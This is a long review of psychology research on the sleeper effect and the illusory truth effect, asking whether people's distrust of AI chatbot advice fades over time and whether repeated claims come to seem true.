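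In both comparisons, discounting cues seldom removed a message's influence completely, and what remained was still there at the follow-up, typically two or three weeks later. So a message can keep influencing people who had reason to doubt it, even without a sleeper effect. Trusted sources also kept some of their advantage over distrusted ones. It fell from 0.45 to 0.24, whereas Hovland and Weiss had seen it vanish.

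Half of the data sets had 27 people or fewer in the group that received a discounting cue, too few to reliably detect an effect of 0.20. Kumkale and Albarracín saw no sign that unfavourable results had gone unpublished, but nearly all of the reports date from before psychologists commonly registered their analysis plans in advance. Almost nine in ten data sets came from university students, and a similar share came from the United States.

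### When discounted messages did gain influence

Results varied more between data sets than chance would explain, so Kumkale and Albarracín looked for conditions under which the rise was larger. One was when people learned of the reason for doubt. If they learned of it before the message, agreement hardly changed afterwards, whatever the other conditions. If they learned of it after the message, agreement rose by 0.24 when they had seen the message more than once, by 0.26 when the issue affected them personally, and by 0.25 when they already knew a lot about it. The rises were smaller when people saw the message only once or knew less about the topic.

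In all these favourable conditions, people probably took in the arguments properly before they found a reason to reject them. An experiment by Mazursky and Schul, described in the review, is consistent with this explanation. Participants who had to imagine driving an advertised car and write down their thoughts about the arguments became more favourable over time, by 0.59, while those without such instructions became slightly less favourable. The groups were small, and both estimates are very imprecise.

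An increase of about 0.25 is significantly larger than the 0.08 increase among people who saw no message. On the imaginary 100-point scale, the rise would be about 6 points, of which 2 would have happened without the message. Kumkale and Albarracín conclude from this that absolute sleeper effects occur, but only under particular conditions.

The evidence for this conclusion is narrower than it looks from the number of data sets. In ten of them, the issue affected participants and the reason for doubt came last. Seven of those are from Gruder's experiments, and two are from a replication with Gruder's materials that Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) reported in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*. The tenth is from unpublished work by Kumkale, Albarracín and a colleague. The conditions also tended to occur together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Kumkale and Albarracín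 report that their conclusions hold without the experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, but dropping those makes the case for issues of personal importance depend even more heavily on Gruder's. Researchers have therefore produced an absolute sleeper effect more than once, but mostly with one set of materials.

Agreement also rose more when the discounting cue had initially cancelled most of the message's influence. When people had been persuaded despite the cue, their agreement tended to fall later. This makes sense, because influence that the cue never suppressed can't return when the cue fades. The pattern may also be partly a statistical artefact. A group that happens to score low on the first measurement will look as though it discounted the message heavily, and will probably score higher next time for no psychological reason. Kumkale and Albarracín call the relationship "perhaps a statistical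 necessity".

The rise in agreement also depended on the kind of cue. Agreement rose by 0.22 when the cue was a disclaimer, such as a note that the message's conclusion was false, but by only 0.02 when it was information that the source was not credible. Timing explains part of this difference, since the disclaimers always came after the message. When participants learned after the message that its source was not credible, the rise was 0.09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The length of the delay had no detectable effect.

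None of these experiments involved AI advice, so applying their conditions to it is guesswork, but most of the conditions look unfavourable to a sleeper effect. Chatbot users know before they read an answer that it comes from an AI. If they distrust AI in general, their reason for doubt comes before the message and concerns the source, and messages of that type showed no average rise. The warnings that worked best in AI experiments also came before the conversation, and they left much of the AI's influence in place. Conditions are more favourable when someone reads a correction after accepting an AI's answer, or thinks an answer through before learning that an AI wrote it. People also tend to ask AI systems about things that matter to them, which was one of the conditions that favoured the effect.

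### Weak arguments from trusted sources

People can discount a message because its arguments are weak, even if they respect its source. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracín, Kumkale and Poyner-Del Vento, 2017) examines whether this kind of doubt also fades over time.

In the first of their three experiments, 215 students evaluated advertisements for a fictitious party in their student government elections. One advertisement gave the party's arguments and another described its candidates. Some students read strong arguments, such as a promise to seek financial support for students with good grades, from candidates who did not seem credible. Others read weak arguments, such as a proposal to spend unused tuition fees on banquets for the student government, from credible candidates. The students gave their opinions, then answered questions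 that drew their attention to either the arguments or the candidates. They gave their opinions again about 45 minutes later.

Across the three experiments, strong arguments from distrusted sources gained influence over time when people had focused on the arguments, as in the usual sleeper effect. When people had focused on the source, weak arguments from credible sources gained influence instead. How easily people recalled the arguments relative to the source accounted statistically for the difference. The third experiment used another topic and a two-week delay, which makes the result more relevant to lasting beliefs than a 45-minute delay would. In the first experiment, however, all four groups saw advertisements, so there was no way to tell whether a rise came from the message or would have happened anyway.

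In the University of Illinois' *‘Sleeper effect’ accounts for durability of weak messages from credible sources*, Albarracín compares the process to a respected brand selling a poor product. She suggests that customers may forget the details of trying the product and come to view it more favourably. Similarly, a person who generally trusts an AI system could notice that one of its arguments is weak and reject it, but weeks later recall only that a system they rely on supported the idea.

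This complicates the prediction that a specific objection should outlast distrust of the source, because an objection helps only while the person remembers it. The resident could easily recall last year's injury total, but a vague impression that the reasoning was weak may last no longer than a vague impression that the source was unreliable.

### Sensational headlines

In *The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025) provide more recent evidence from five experiments on headlines that open with a word such as "Shocking!" or "Warning!". They reasoned that readers take such words as a sign of poor journalism. According to Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, 503 people in the first experiment rated headlines related to the COVID-19 pandemic. Some saw "Shocking! Smoking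 may bring lower back pain", while others saw the same claim without the first word. Everyone rated the claims again 54 days later, without the sensational openings.

The openings lowered belief at first, but after 54 days, people who had seen them believed the claims more than they had on the first day. The same happened in the second experiment, which used general health headlines and a two-week delay. Belief also recovered when people had read a full article under the headline, and in the last experiment it recovered for related claims the headline had not mentioned. Across all five experiments, the initial drop and the later rise were both medium-sized.

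Other research also supports the initial drop. In two experiments, Phillips, Rand and Pennycook found that people believed false headlines less when the wording was more emotional, as long as no fact-check accompanied them.

The rise is harder to interpret. Petrova describes comparisons between sensational and plain headlines, but none with people who saw no headline. Such comparisons can show that the effect of the sensational wording wore off, which would be a relative sleeper effect, but not that the headlines gained influence. Participants also rated the same claims twice, so some of the rise may have come from the illusory truth effect.

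The claims were true, because the researchers did not want to leave people with false beliefs. Participants could have come across other evidence for them during the 54 days, which is less likely with invented claims. All the participants were Chinese and all the claims concerned health, so the results may not hold for other readers or for political topics. Petrova suggests that people might forget warning labels on false content in the same way, but the experiments tested neither labels nor false content.

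Another possible explanation for the rise is that the second questionnaire left out the sensational word. People might have believed the plain version more on the first day too, if they had seen it. The fourth experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Some participants were reminded of the original headline, including "Shocking!", before they gave their second rating, and their belief had still risen. If the rise is real, it therefore did not depend on people forgetting the word that had made them doubtful.

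## Why distrust might fade before the advice does

Psychologists have three main explanations for why a rejected message might gain influence. People may forget where it came from. They may remember the source but no longer think of it when the subject comes up. Or the reason for doubt may lose its force sooner than the message does, even if people can still describe that reason. The explanations differ on whether reminding someone that a figure came from a chatbot would be enough to bring back their doubts.

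### Forgetting and dissociation

Hovland's wartime team favoured the explanation that people forget the source of a message. If they were right, people whose agreement rises over time should be unable to say who gave them the message.

Hovland and Weiss asked their students to name the author of each article. Immediately after reading, the students could name a distrusted source about 93% of the time. Four weeks later they could still do so about 63% of the time, much the same as for trusted sources. Students who had not already agreed with the distrusted author remembered the source least often, at 55%, compared with 77% for those who had. This gives the forgetting explanation some support, because only people who don't already agree can be won over. But the students whose opinions shifted showed no clear difference in memory, although there were too few of them for a proper test.

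Hovland and Weiss therefore proposed dissociation, in which people still remember the source but no longer think of it when they think about the message. If the resident's neighbour asked where she got the figure of 200, she would say it came from a chatbot and that she hadn't believed it. If he asked only how many injuries the limit would prevent, she might think of 200 without thinking of the chatbot. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when a position is so closely tied to its source that thinking about the issue brings the source to mind.

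Dissociation implies that a reminder of the source, given just before the delayed measurement, should bring back the doubt. Kelman and Hovland tested this in *"Reinstatement" of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change* (1953). The trusted communicator's advantage over the distrusted one faded among people who received no reminder and returned among those who did. This result fits both dissociation and forgetting, because a reminder would also help someone who had forgotten the source completely. Kumkale and Albarracín point to better evidence for dissociation, which is that people in these early studies could still remember the distrusted source at the follow-up. According to Gillig and Greenwald, Kelman and Hovland's significant result was a difference between the two sources, not a reliable rise in agreement with the distrusted one. Their experiment therefore helps explain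 relative sleeper effects more than absolute ones.

### Four requirements

In *Empirical tests of the absolute sleeper effect* (1978), Gruder and colleagues argued that most earlier experiments had never given dissociation a fair chance. They set out four requirements:

1. The message must change people's attitudes substantially on its own.
2. The discounting cue must completely cancel that change at first.
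3. The cue and the message must come apart in memory.
4. They must come apart while the message would still have some effect on its own.

In the first experiment, 161 students read one of two messages with a discounting cue. One message met the requirements, and agreement with it rose over five weeks. In the second experiment, 493 students read a message with one of five cues. The three cues that met the requirements produced an absolute sleeper effect after six weeks, and the other two did not.

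These requirements describe only what has to happen in people's minds. Pratkanis and colleagues ran 17 experiments to find out how a researcher can make it happen.

### Seventeen experiments

In the first 16 experiments, 478 people read short messages on a computer, up to 50 of them in an hour. Some messages praised an invented brand and named either its manufacturer or the magazine Consumer Reports as the source. Others took a side on a policy, such as arguing against making Puerto Rico a US state. The delay between a message and the question about it was measured in screens, so it lasted minutes rather than weeks.

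In the first four experiments, Pratkanis and colleagues named the source before the message. The gap between trusted and distrusted sources narrowed in all four, but agreement with the distrusted source never rose significantly. The researchers then tried naming the source afterwards. In the seventh experiment this produced a significant rise of 0.31, but a nearly exact repetition produced a rise of only 0.04. These figures are the trend over time divided by its variability, so they are not comparable with the effect sizes in the meta-analysis. Two other significant rises also failed to replicate, including one for a source named before the message.

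The researchers next tried to produce the effect deliberately. They had participants write down the best argument in each message, which made the messages more persuasive, but the source had no detectable influence on opinion. When they also asked participants to rate the source's trustworthiness as soon as they learned who it was, there was a rise of 0.08, which was borderline until the researchers excluded three weak messages. With stronger messages, participants hardly discounted anything and there was no significant rise. When the researchers kept the stronger messages and added a long warning about unreliable sources, agreement rose early in the session and then fell back.

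Of the 26 tests in these experiments, 21 showed no significant sleeper effect. In four of the five that did, the discounting cue came after the message. The average change was a rise of 0.065 when the cue came after the message and a fall of 0.016 when it came before or alongside it. The order therefore seems to matter, but even putting the cue after the message produced a very weak effect.

In the last experiment, which used paper booklets, students read Gruder's 1,000-word article against the four-day working week, going through each paragraph twice and underlining its main point. Some of them then read an editor's note saying that a new study had shown the conclusion to be false and the opposite true. The article also contained phrases such as "any intelligent person has no choice but to believe", which the researchers included to provoke resistance. The students rated the author and gave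 their opinions. Six weeks later an interviewer reached 294 of the original 400 by telephone, supposedly for an unrelated survey.

Agreement rose significantly, by 0.30, among students who saw the note after the article. Among those who read a shortened article, it rose by 0.23, which was not quite significant. Students who saw the note first were somewhat persuaded by the article at the start, and their agreement then fell slightly, by 0.08.

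Pratkanis and colleagues concluded that a reliable sleeper effect requires people to note the important arguments, encounter the discounting cue afterwards and then immediately rate the source. The evidence is strongest for the order of the cue. The evidence for the rating step comes largely from comparing separate experiments, one with 20 participants that produced a rise of 0.02 and another with 60 that produced a rise of 0.08. The clearest success also used a single topic, and Gruder's team had failed to get the effect with a message opposing a law that let drivers turn right at a red light.

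### Differential decay

Dissociation did not easily explain why order mattered. If the link between a message and its source weakens on its own, it should weaken whichever came first. Pratkanis and colleagues acknowledged that dissociation could explain the result if a cue that comes after the message forms a weaker link from the start, but they preferred differential decay as an explanation.

One explanation treats the discounting cue, the reason to doubt a message, as a second message that argues the opposite way. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people two opposing messages in close succession. The second message had more influence right away, but the first had more after a delay. The same could happen when a reader takes in an argument and then learns why she should doubt it. Both affect her opinion, but the effect of the doubt fades faster. If she learns the reason for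 doubt before reading the message, she is more likely to argue with it as she reads, which makes the message less persuasive and ties it more firmly to its source.

| Explanation | What people lose | Can they name the reason for doubt later? | Likely effect of a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Memory of the source | No | Restores the doubt |
| Dissociation | The link between message and source | Yes, if someone asks | Restores the doubt |
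| Differential decay | The effect of the doubt on their opinion | Possibly | Small, unless it makes the case for doubt again |

The last entry is an inference from the explanation, since Pratkanis and colleagues did not test reminders. It fits Kelman and Hovland's result less well than it fits the headline experiments by Zhou and colleagues, in which belief recovered even among people reminded of the sensational wording. The final experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. After six weeks, only 8.4% of participants could say what the editor's note had told them, but simple forgetting would also produce that result. Kumkale and Albarracín regard the three explanations as very similar, because researchers can't conclusively tell a lost memory from one that is hard to retrieve.

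### A simple model

Pratkanis and colleagues drew differential decay as two fading curves that pull in opposite directions. A simple formula can represent their drawing:

influence(t) = m·exp(−at) − c·exp(−bt)

Here t is the number of days since the person read the message and met the discounting cue. The message alone would have an initial influence of m, and the cue reduces that by c. The message's effect fades at rate a and the cue's at rate b. Influence initially changes at a rate of bc − am, so it rises at first only if bc exceeds am.

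Suppose that m and c are both 10 points on a 100-point scale, a is 0.02 per day and b is 0.10 per day. The message's effect then halves about every 35 days and the doubt's effect about every 7. Influence starts at zero, peaks at about 5.3 near day 20 and then declines. If the doubt is milder, with c at 2, influence starts at 8 and never rises, because the loss from the fading message offsets any gain from the fading doubt. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

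| Day | No doubt (c = 0) | Mild doubt (c = 2) | Strong doubt (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| 42 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| 90 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Only the strong doubters show a sleeper effect, yet the message influences them least throughout. In this model, fading doubt can restore only the influence that doubt removed, so a discounted message never becomes more influential than it would have been without the cue. By six weeks, the strength of people's doubt on the first day makes almost no difference.

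The condition for a rise can also be written as b/a > m/c. In the earlier example, the resident's distrust cut the shift in her estimate from 50 to 10, so m is 50 and c is 40, and her doubt would have to fade more than 1.25 times as fast as the effect of the figure. The more effective AI warnings removed between a quarter and a half of the AI's influence. For a rise to follow, the effect of a warning that removed half would have to fade more than twice as fast as the effect of the conversation, and the effect of one that removed a quarter would have to fade more than four times as fast.

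The formula assumes that people first take in the whole message and then subtract their doubts. Someone who argues with a chatbot as she reads may never accept its points, which lowers m. If so, forgetting the warning later would not make her believe them. This may be why cues that come before the message rarely lead to a later rise in belief.

### Does AI advice meet the requirements?

If AI advice met the four requirements of Gruder and colleagues, we should expect people who reject it to move towards it later. There is good evidence that AI messages can persuade on their own. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, for instance, AI-written policy messages moved people by almost 10 points out of 100. But those messages contained arguments, and a bare figure such as the chatbot's 200 might persuade few people even if it came from a trusted source. It would then have little influence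 to regain.

Distrust must also cancel this influence, and that requirement is much harder to meet. Labels usually have little effect, and a familiar AI brand may even make people more likely to accept an answer. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026) presented 103 people with prepared answers to reasoning problems, labelled either "ChatGPT" or "computer". Participants accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labelled "computer".

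Many people also fail to notice a label. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, had 774 adults in Germany read a short text about nutrition. For about half of them, a note directly below the text attributed it to ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence. Of the 383 people who saw the note, only 41.5% later said that the text had named its author, and only 135 (35%) correctly identified an AI. The note had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the text or on whether they intended to follow it. Placing the note after the message favors a sleeper effect, but most readers had formed no distrust that could later fade. They answered in the same sitting, so the low figure reflects inattention more than gradual forgetting.

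On average, even the stronger warnings leave at least half of an AI's influence in place. Some users may still reject an answer outright, as the resident nearly did, but an average would not show this.

Whether people recall the advice without the doubt depends partly on where the subject comes up again. Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. If the resident returns to her old conversation, the notice and the chat window itself may each reinstate her doubt. When her neighbour asks about the speed limit in the street, she sees neither. Labels that stay on screen could therefore work well in the app and poorly outside it, though none of the experiments described so far compared the two settings.

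General distrust of AI doesn't depend on remembering one message. In six weeks the resident will probably still believe that chatbots invent figures, so to discount the 200 she needs only to remember or guess that it came from one. Studies of advertising suggest how people make such guesses. Participants in *Source memory for advertisements* had fairly poor memory for where claims came from, and were more likely to attribute implausible claims to advertising. In *Coping with high advertising exposure*, participants who did not remember a source guessed "advertising" more readily than a comparison group guessed an equivalent trustworthy source. People who expect to meet unreliable AI content may similarly attribute an odd claim to AI and discount it without remembering its source. That would protect them from implausible errors but not from false figures that sound about right.

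General distrust can also weaken for reasons unrelated to memory. Hovland and Weiss considered whether people might remember a source but come to think more highly of it, and found no significant change in how their students rated the sources. Such a change seems more likely with a chatbot than with Pravda. Someone who starts using a chatbot every day and finds it helpful may reconsider an answer she once dismissed, even though she still remembers where it came from and why she dismissed it.

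People's memory for AI content is often poor. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people in the United States and Britain to think of solutions to problems such as ocean plastic waste, then write a sentence about each idea. Participants worked with a chatbot on half of the ideas and half of the sentences. About a week later, they reread their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had produced the idea and the sentence alone or with AI.

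When participants had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves, they correctly identified the source of the idea 92.4% of the time. When they had used AI for both steps, they were right 79.3% of the time. But when the idea had come from the chatbot and they had written the sentence themselves, they were right only 37.7% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and mostly claimed the AI's idea as their own. They rated their confidence in these answers at 80 out of 100, only slightly below the 85 for work they had done entirely alone, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

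This is a serious problem for any safeguard that depends on people knowing what came from an AI. It may also matter for the sleeper effect, because Pratkanis and colleagues made their messages more persuasive by having people write down the best argument. Putting an AI's point into one's own words could make the point more persuasive and its source harder to remember.

However, the participants in the study by Zindulka and colleagues were using the chatbot's ideas, not rejecting them. People may remember the source of a claim better if they noticed something wrong with it. Zindulka and colleagues also didn't test memory on the first day, so their results show how poor participants' memory was after a week but not how much it had declined.

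Doubts can also get lost when people pass advice on, even if nobody forgets them. König and colleagues asked participants to retell the nutrition text in a message to a friend. Of the 569 people who wrote one, 17 mentioned AI. About half of the participants had seen no label and so had no reason to mention it, but most of those who had seen one also seem to have left it out. A friend who receives such a message gets the advice without the warning.

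The last requirement is that the advice still has some force when the doubt has faded. If both fade at the same rate, the model predicts no rise. This is hard to check in practice. In the final experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues, people who read the article without the editor's note had lost much of their agreement after six weeks. By a test that Gruder and colleagues had proposed, too little was left for a sleeper effect, but one appeared anyway. Pratkanis and colleagues attributed this to the imprecision of the estimate. Whether AI advice meets the requirement depends on how long a chatbot's influence lasts in people who had no reason to doubt it.

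### Errors discovered later

AI advice most resembles the successful experiments when people accept it first and discover an error later. Suppose the resident believes the chatbot's figure and bases a letter to the council on it. The next morning, she learns that the chatbot had misread a report. By then she has already thought about the figure and used it in her own argument, though her new reason for doubt may be strong enough to cancel the figure's influence for the moment. Gruder's editor's note similarly told people who had just studied an article that its conclusion was false.

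Participants in the experiments rated the source's trustworthiness, but the resident probably won't stop to rate the chatbot's. Pratkanis and colleagues thought that making this rating strengthened the doubt at first and helped keep it separate from the message in memory. The closest everyday equivalent might be pressing a thumbs-down button.

She would also doubt the figure itself, not just its source, which might make her doubt last longer. Gillig and Greenwald had planned to compare how long these two kinds of doubt last. They replayed their talks in short segments and asked some participants what they had thought the first time. People who heard a distrusted speaker mostly dismissed the source, but those who had watched a rebuttal beforehand mostly argued with the content. Without a sleeper effect, the researchers could not find out which kind of rejection lasted longer.

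The editor's note is a reason for caution, because few people could recall it six weeks later even though it directly contradicted the article's conclusion. The resident might better remember an objection she worked out herself, such as the one based on last year's injury total.

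## How repetition makes claims seem true, even from distrusted sources

The resident read the chatbot's figure once, but she might see it again in a search summary, on a campaign leaflet or in another chat before her neighbour asks about it. Each repetition could make the figure seem truer, through the illusory truth effect. Unlike the sleeper effect, this effect requires repetition, but no initial doubt and hardly any delay. Someone who discounts an AI's advice could be subject to both.

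### The standard experiment

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes the 1977 experiment, in which participants rated the truth of plausible statements in three sessions. Some were true, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", and some were false, such as the claim that the capybara is the largest marsupial. Half of the statements in the later sessions were repeats, and participants rated these as truer each time, whether or not they were true.

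Most researchers now use a shorter version:

1. Participants read a list of statements that few people know to be true or false. They often do an unrelated task at the same time, such as rating how interesting each statement is.
2. They wait for anything from a few seconds to several months.
3. They rate the truth of a mixed list of old and new statements, for example from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).
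4. The researchers subtract the average rating of the new statements from that of the repeated ones. They usually rotate which statements are new, so that the difference can't come from the statements themselves.

The new statements serve as a control, like the no-message group in a sleeper-effect study, so the difference between repeated and new statements measures influence.

The leading explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. A statement is easier to read the second time, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. They have some reason to, because familiar claims are often true. Hassan and Barber point to experiments in which people also found statements truer, without repetition, when the font was easy to read or the speech was easy to understand. When researchers teach people to associate ease with falsehood, the effect can reverse. According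 to a related explanation, the referential theory, reading a statement strengthens the links between its concepts in memory, which makes the statement seem more coherent later.

In these experiments, participants judge a statement they are given. If the neighbour asks, "Is it true that the limit would prevent 200 injuries?", the resident may find the figure familiar and therefore plausible. If he asks how many injuries it would prevent, she has to come up with a number herself, and the standard experiment doesn't test whether repetition would affect her answer.

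*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect of repetition on truth ratings at g = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings on a six-point scale had a standard deviation of 1 point, repeated statements would score about 0.37 points higher than new ones. The meta-analysis excluded studies that showed people a statement several times before the test, so this is the effect of a single earlier reading.

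The estimate of 0.37 includes a correction for small studies, which reported suspiciously large effects, probably in part because disappointing results went unpublished. Without the correction, the average was about 0.57. The correction is less accurate when results vary as much as these did, so 0.37 is approximate. The effect was similar for true and false statements. It was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements such as trivia (0.41).

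### Fading with time

Explanations for the effect differ in what they predict after a delay. If the effect comes from fluency, it should shrink, because the fluency gained from the first reading should fade over time. If it comes from source dissociation, in which people remember a statement but not where they saw it, it should grow. As participants forget that a claim came from a list in an experiment, they might attribute it to a more credible source.

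Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, tested this by following the same people for a month. British participants sorted 64 trivia statements into topics such as geography and sport. They rated 16 of these statements and 16 new ones immediately, and did the same with different statements after a day, a week and a month. The analysis included 567 people, 507 of whom provided data at the last session.

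| Delay | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 |
| 1 day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| 1 week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 |
| 1 month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 |

The effect shrank by over 40% in a day and about 80% in a month, though it was still statistically significant at the end. The share of people who rated repeated statements higher on average fell from 75% to 61%. Fluency predicts this decline, whereas source dissociation predicts that the effect should grow over time.

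Henderson and colleagues' result is more convincing than earlier evidence suggesting that delay made no difference, because they compared the same people across delays and drew the statements from a single pool. A 2010 meta-analysis found no relationship between delay and the size of the effect, and Ye and colleagues found no steady trend, where the effect was 0.46 with no delay and 0.25 after more than a week. Those comparisons were mostly between studies with different people and materials.

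This result is weaker evidence about advice that people have rejected, because Henderson and colleagues deliberately didn't tell participants that half of the statements were false. Most participants therefore probably had little doubt that could fade. In the model with two fading curves, c would then be close to zero, and influence could only decline. The result suggests that forgetting the source isn't the main cause of the ordinary illusory truth effect, but it doesn't show what happens when people start out suspicious.

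### More repetitions

Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, sent trivia statements to Americans by text message, five a day for 15 days. Participants replied by rating how interesting each statement was. On day 16 they rated the truth of ten key statements, each of which they had seen 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey. The analysis covered 435 people.

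Belief rose with every increase in the number of views, but by less and less per view. Judging by how the researchers coded the number of views, each doubling added about 0.25 points on a six-point scale. In symbols, for a statement seen n times:

rating(n) ≈ rating(1) + 0.25 × log₂(n)

From one view to 16, each doubling of the number of views adds a quarter of a point to the rating, or about a full point in total. True statements scored 0.93 points higher than false ones on average, so a false statement seen 16 times would seem about as true as a true one seen once.

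Spacing the views further apart than consecutive days made no detectable difference. However, the statements viewed on consecutive days were also shown closer to the final survey, which may have hidden an advantage of spacing.

Hassan and Barber tested larger numbers. In the second of their two experiments, participants saw statements up to 27 times in a session of about an hour, and 57 people rated them a week later:

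| Earlier views | Mean truth rating (6-point scale) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.78 |
| 18 | 4.72 |
| 27 | 4.87 |

The first view added 0.62 points, and the next 26 combined added 0.61. Beyond nine views, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The curve is logarithmic, so it never stops rising, but the gains soon become too small to matter. The first experiment, with 51 people and up to nine views, produced a similar curve.

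The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. When people had seen a claim once, a week earlier, Hassan and Barber found an effect more than twice as large as Henderson and colleagues did, even though Hassan and Barber used a shorter scale. Hassan and Barber's samples were also small, and many people who completed the first session were missing from their final analysis.

Fazio and colleagues used a computer model of memory to explore why the gains shrink. In the model, each encounter leaves an imperfect copy of the statement in memory, and a statement seems familiar when it matches many stored copies. The model did not reproduce the curve when every encounter left an equally good copy. It fitted much better when familiar statements left poorer copies, which might happen if people pay less attention to what they have already read. Fazio and colleagues regard this as one possible explanation.

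More repetition doesn't always make people believe a claim more. In an experiment by Koch and Zerback, which Hassan and Barber describe, people read a newspaper interview in which the founder of a microcredit system said up to seven times that microcredit had reduced poverty. Repetition directly made the claim seem truer, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, so they trusted the speaker less and resisted the claim. A chatbot that kept returning to the same point in one conversation might provoke a similar reaction. Repetition spread over several weeks would probably be less noticeable.

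### When people have reason to doubt

Repetition can increase belief even when people know a source is unreliable, as Hassan and Barber note, citing an experiment by Henkel and Mattson. But stronger reasons for doubt can cancel or reverse the effect. Ye and colleagues grouped studies by what participants learned about a statement's truth around the time they first read it. With no such information, the effect was 0.43. When something suggested the statement was false, the effect was −0.18, meaning people rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

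The review's *Supplementary Information* divides this evidence by the type of information:

| Information about the statement | Effect of repetition (g) | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Reliable source | 0.64 | 0.40 to 0.87 | 16 |
| Unreliable source | −0.21 | −0.44 to 0.02 | 16 |
| Label such as "false" or "disputed" | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 | 5 |
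| Wording such as "it is unlikely that" | 0.01 | −0.27 to 0.29 | 10 |
| Feedback afterwards that it was false | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 | 7 |

The result for unreliable sources may not apply to the resident's chatbot, which is only sometimes wrong. It includes studies in which participants learned, for example, that every statement in a female voice was false, so they could simply believe the opposite. Ye and colleagues point out that information about a source may help only if people remember it when they judge the claim. They had too few studies of each kind to test whether the protection lasts, which matters most for a later change of belief.

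In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) studied advertising, a source closer to a chatbot because it is biased but often accurate. In their first experiment, 527 people in an online panel, nearly all German speakers, read 60 statements about invented brands. Each statement either had a coloured label identifying it as advertising or as the result of a scientific study, or had no label. After about a minute of arithmetic, participants rated the truth of these statements and 60 new ones, all without labels.

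Participants rated repeated statements as truer than new ones. Repeated advertising claims scored slightly lower than other repeated claims, but the gap was very small and could have been chance. It made no difference whether 20% or 60% of the statements were advertising. So a clear, truthful label that people had seen only minutes before did little to stop repetition from making a claim more believable.

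The second experiment, with 519 people, differed only in that participants judged the truth of each statement when they first read it. They rated advertising claims lower from the start, and in the later round of ratings they judged repeated statements no truer than new ones. Advertising claims still scored slightly lower than other repeated claims. Bell and colleagues suggest that people who judge a claim store that judgment in memory, and sometimes retrieve it later instead of relying on how familiar the claim seems.

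In the experiments by Bell and colleagues, the labels gave everyone a reason to discount the advertisements, but people who merely read the advertisements apparently made little use of it. Across studies, Ye and colleagues likewise found that repetition had less effect when people first judged whether the statements were true. The effect was 0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 0.47 when people read passively and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task.

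This should help people who consciously discount AI advice. The resident was judging the figure's accuracy when she decided that the chatbot had probably made it up. Someone who skims an AI summary while looking for something else doesn't make that judgment, and a small "AI-generated" label might not prompt them to.

The protection seems to be brief. Ye and colleagues say that it disappears after about two days. In a 2014 experiment by Nadarevic and Erdfelder, people judged statements when they first read them. Henderson and colleagues report that there was no illusory truth effect after ten minutes but a clear one after a week, when the average difference between repeated and new statements was 0.54 standard deviations of the individual differences. Both tests compared repeated statements with new ones, so the measured influence of the earlier reading had grown. This is the closest that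 research on repetition comes to a sleeper effect.

Alternatively, people may have given the same ratings again after ten minutes to be consistent, since they could probably remember many of them. That would hide any influence that repeating the claims already had. The participants were also judging ordinary trivia, not advice from a source they distrusted. The experiment therefore gives reason to expect that careful judgment protects people less after a week, but doesn't establish that rejected claims in particular become more believable.

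General warnings are another possible safeguard. *Only half of what I'll tell you is true* (Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz, 2020) found in three experiments that warning people they would read false statements cut the effect by more than half. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* (Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani, 2026) also found that repetition increased belief less when people were warned. However, Ye and colleagues detected no benefit when they compared studies with and without warnings.

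The experiments are better evidence on this point, because the studies in the meta-analysis differed in many other ways. A warning may also add little when participants are already judging accuracy. Many chatbots permanently display a similar warning that they can make mistakes. But participants in an experiment read the instructions once, just before the statements, while regular chatbot users have probably stopped noticing the warning.

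### When repetition is good evidence

Orchinik, Rand and Bhui argue in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* that it is reasonable to believe repeated claims when a source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. Errors vary while the truth stays the same, so a claim that keeps coming up is more likely to be true.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a question has ten possible answers, and a source gives the right one 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. If the source independently gives the same answer twice, the chance that the answer is right rises from 60% to about 95%, because the source would seldom pick the same wrong answer twice. For a source that is right only 5% of the time, the same repetition lowers the chance from 5% to about 2%. People should therefore believe repeated claims more when the source is good and less when it is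 very bad.

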